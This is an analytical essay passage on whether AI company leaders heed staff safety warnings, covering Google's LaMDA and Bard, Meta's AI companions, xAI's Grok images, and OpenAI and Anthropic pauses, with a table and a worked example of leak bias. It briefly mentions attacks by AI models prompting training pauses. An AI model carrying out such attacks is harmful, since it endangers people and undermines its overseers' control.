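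If staff are right, some leaders' research experience may have gone out of date, as the expertise of Nokia's leaders did. But Mills's sources are anonymous and chose to talk, so Mills would have heard the same story at a firm where most employees trusted their leaders and two dozen didn't.

Other employees have made their case publicly, and some of their leaders joined them. Nolan reports that more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the American government to help create a way to slow frontier AI development if necessary. Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. Leaders gave up little by supporting the letter, as with the calls for common limits.

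### Google, Meta and xAI

Google held back a chatbot and then released a similar one. In 2021, two of its researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to give the public access to a chatbot they had helped build, which Google later called LaMDA. Executives refused, at least once because the chatbot didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness, according to a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report. The two researchers left to start their own company.

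After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's leaders hurried to respond with a chatbot called Bard. In March 2023, two Google employees whose job was to review AI products recommended against launching Bard because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. The New York Times reported that the director of their group changed their assessment to play down the risks. The director said that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added some risks, and that the reviewers weren't supposed to decide whether an experimental product should go ahead.

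Google launched Bard that month and called it an experiment. Bloomberg separately found internal messages in which employees begged the company not to launch it, so the warnings are well established, though the director's motives remain unclear. Bard made many mistakes, but it does not seem to have done the serious harm that the reviewers feared. Google's leaders may have judged the danger correctly or simply been lucky.

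In early 2024, child-safety staff at Meta criticised plans for AI companions that could hold romantic conversations. In messages included in court documents that Reuters described in January 2026, employees said they had pushed hard for parents to be able to switch the companions off, but Mark Zuckerberg had decided against it. Zuckerberg felt competitive pressure too. According to a 2025 Wall Street Journal story, he told staff he had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and wouldn't miss out on this.

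The documents are real, but New Mexico's attorney general chose them for a lawsuit against Meta. Meta says he was selective and that the same records show Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit companions away from younger users. Both accounts could be true, since someone can forbid explicit conversations and still reject a way for parents to turn the companions off. Shortly before the trial, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters until it could offer a version with parental controls.

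The record at xAI is similar. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that safety staff at X, the social network that belongs to xAI, had repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. CNN reported that Elon Musk wanted fewer restrictions on image generation. From late December, users made huge numbers of sexualised images of real people with Grok, xAI's model, and regulators in several countries began investigations. X then limited the feature to paying customers and later blocked users from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothes. The accounts of the warnings come from unnamed employees, but the images and the restrictions are public record.

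Neither Zuckerberg nor Musk needed technical expertise to understand the warnings in their safety staff's memos. Anyone can see the problem with a chatbot that flirts with a fourteen-year-old. These two cases therefore count against the idea that leaders ignore warnings mainly because they don't understand them.

### The same leaders under different pressure

All five leaders have both gone ahead despite a risk and held back because of one:

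| Leader | AI researcher? | Went ahead | Held back | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | No | GPT-4o update, 2025; tests kept to schedule, 2026 | Training pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra, later in 2026 | The Hugging Face attack; a rule in the safety framework; political attention |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Yes | Dropped the promise to pause, February 2026 | First Claude, 2022; training and release pauses, later in 2026 | Rivals' progress; attacks by AI models; the founders' voting control |
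| Sundar Pichai (Google) | No | Bard, 2023 | LaMDA, 2021 | ChatGPT |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | No | AI companions without parental controls, 2024 | Teenagers' access to AI characters, 2026 | An approaching trial |
| Elon Musk (xAI) | No | Looser limits on Grok's images, 2025 | Limits on editing photographs, 2026 | Investigations by regulators |

A leader's education and career can't explain why the same person makes opposite decisions six months apart. Such reversals favour the view that incentives and structure matter most. They don't rule out an effect of expertise, because a former researcher might hold back more often than others under the same pressure. Testing this would require comparing leaders who faced the same choice at the same time.

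Google is the clearest case because Pichai was in charge both times and Bard used a version of the same technology, but a competitor, ChatGPT, had appeared in between. In the threshold model of warnings, ChatGPT gave Google more to lose by delaying. The comparison is still imperfect because Google's engineers had also had more than a year to make the system safer, and the public had got used to chatbots that make things up, so a mistake would embarrass the company less.

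The changes at OpenAI are harder to interpret because the Hugging Face attack increased the political and commercial pressure to pause and also provided new evidence that the models were dangerous. A leader who cared only about incentives or only about safety would have paused in either case. Rivals' pauses also gave OpenAI less reason to fear falling behind if it waited.

Altman, Zuckerberg and Musk held back only after harm had become public, although staff had predicted it earlier. Amodei held back the first Claude before it had harmed anyone, and Pichai did the same with LaMDA. One would hope for this from a leader who understands the technology, but Pichai is an engineer who has never been an AI researcher.

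Pressure alone doesn't explain all of Amodei's decisions. In February 2026, the month in which Anthropic loosened its framework, the Pentagon demanded that the company drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei refused, although the government threatened to cut the company off from defence work and then did so. His values clearly matter too, even though he gave way to competition on another promise. It is unclear whether those values come from his scientific training, since the executives who made Google's early decision on LaMDA and the engineers who launched Challenger also had scientific training.

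There is little sign that researchers who run AI firms overrule their staff more than other leaders do. Most of the known cases of ignored warnings happened under chief executives without research careers, but this would be expected even if background made no difference, because four of the five leaders in the table have no such career. Demis Hassabis, the other prominent researcher in charge of frontier models, isn't in the table because no similar dispute under his leadership of Google DeepMind has become public in comparable detail. One researcher is too few to show whether expertise makes leaders more or less likely to heed warnings.

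### Warnings that stay private

Ignored warnings are much more likely to become public than heeded ones. An employee whose warning the company rejected has a reason to contact a reporter, and if harm follows, the reporter has a story. When a manager responds to a warning by delaying a test for a week and fixing the fault, there is little to report.

Suppose a firm's leaders receive 100 sound warnings in a year, act on 70 and ignore 30. If half of the ignored warnings leak and a tenth of the others become known, the public hears about 15 warnings that leaders ignored and 7 that they acted on. The firm then seems to ignore 68 percent of its warnings (15 out of 22), more than twice the true share of 30 percent.

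This also distorts comparisons between firms. A second firm with the same record could have employees who are more loyal or more afraid, so that only 3 of its 30 ignored warnings leak. If the public hears of those 3 and of 7 heeded warnings, the firm seems to ignore only 30 percent. If employees trust a former researcher more than a career manager and complain less to the press, the researcher's firm will look safer than it is. OpenAI has been the subject of more leaks than Anthropic, which could reflect worse decisions, more attention from reporters or angrier staff.

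Firms partly correct the bias by announcing their own caution, but they choose what to announce. Nolan observes that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety while both were preparing to sell shares. A firm benefits from publicising a pause that makes it look responsible, but may not benefit from publicising one that reveals how close it came to an accident. Anthropic's several weeks without training show that a firm can stop important work for some time before outsiders find out.

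AI firms probably already have records that would give a fairer picture of how their leaders respond to warnings. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to let employees report serious dangers anonymously, and to share those reports and the company's responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The law doesn't require developers to publish how many warnings they receive or how often they act on them.
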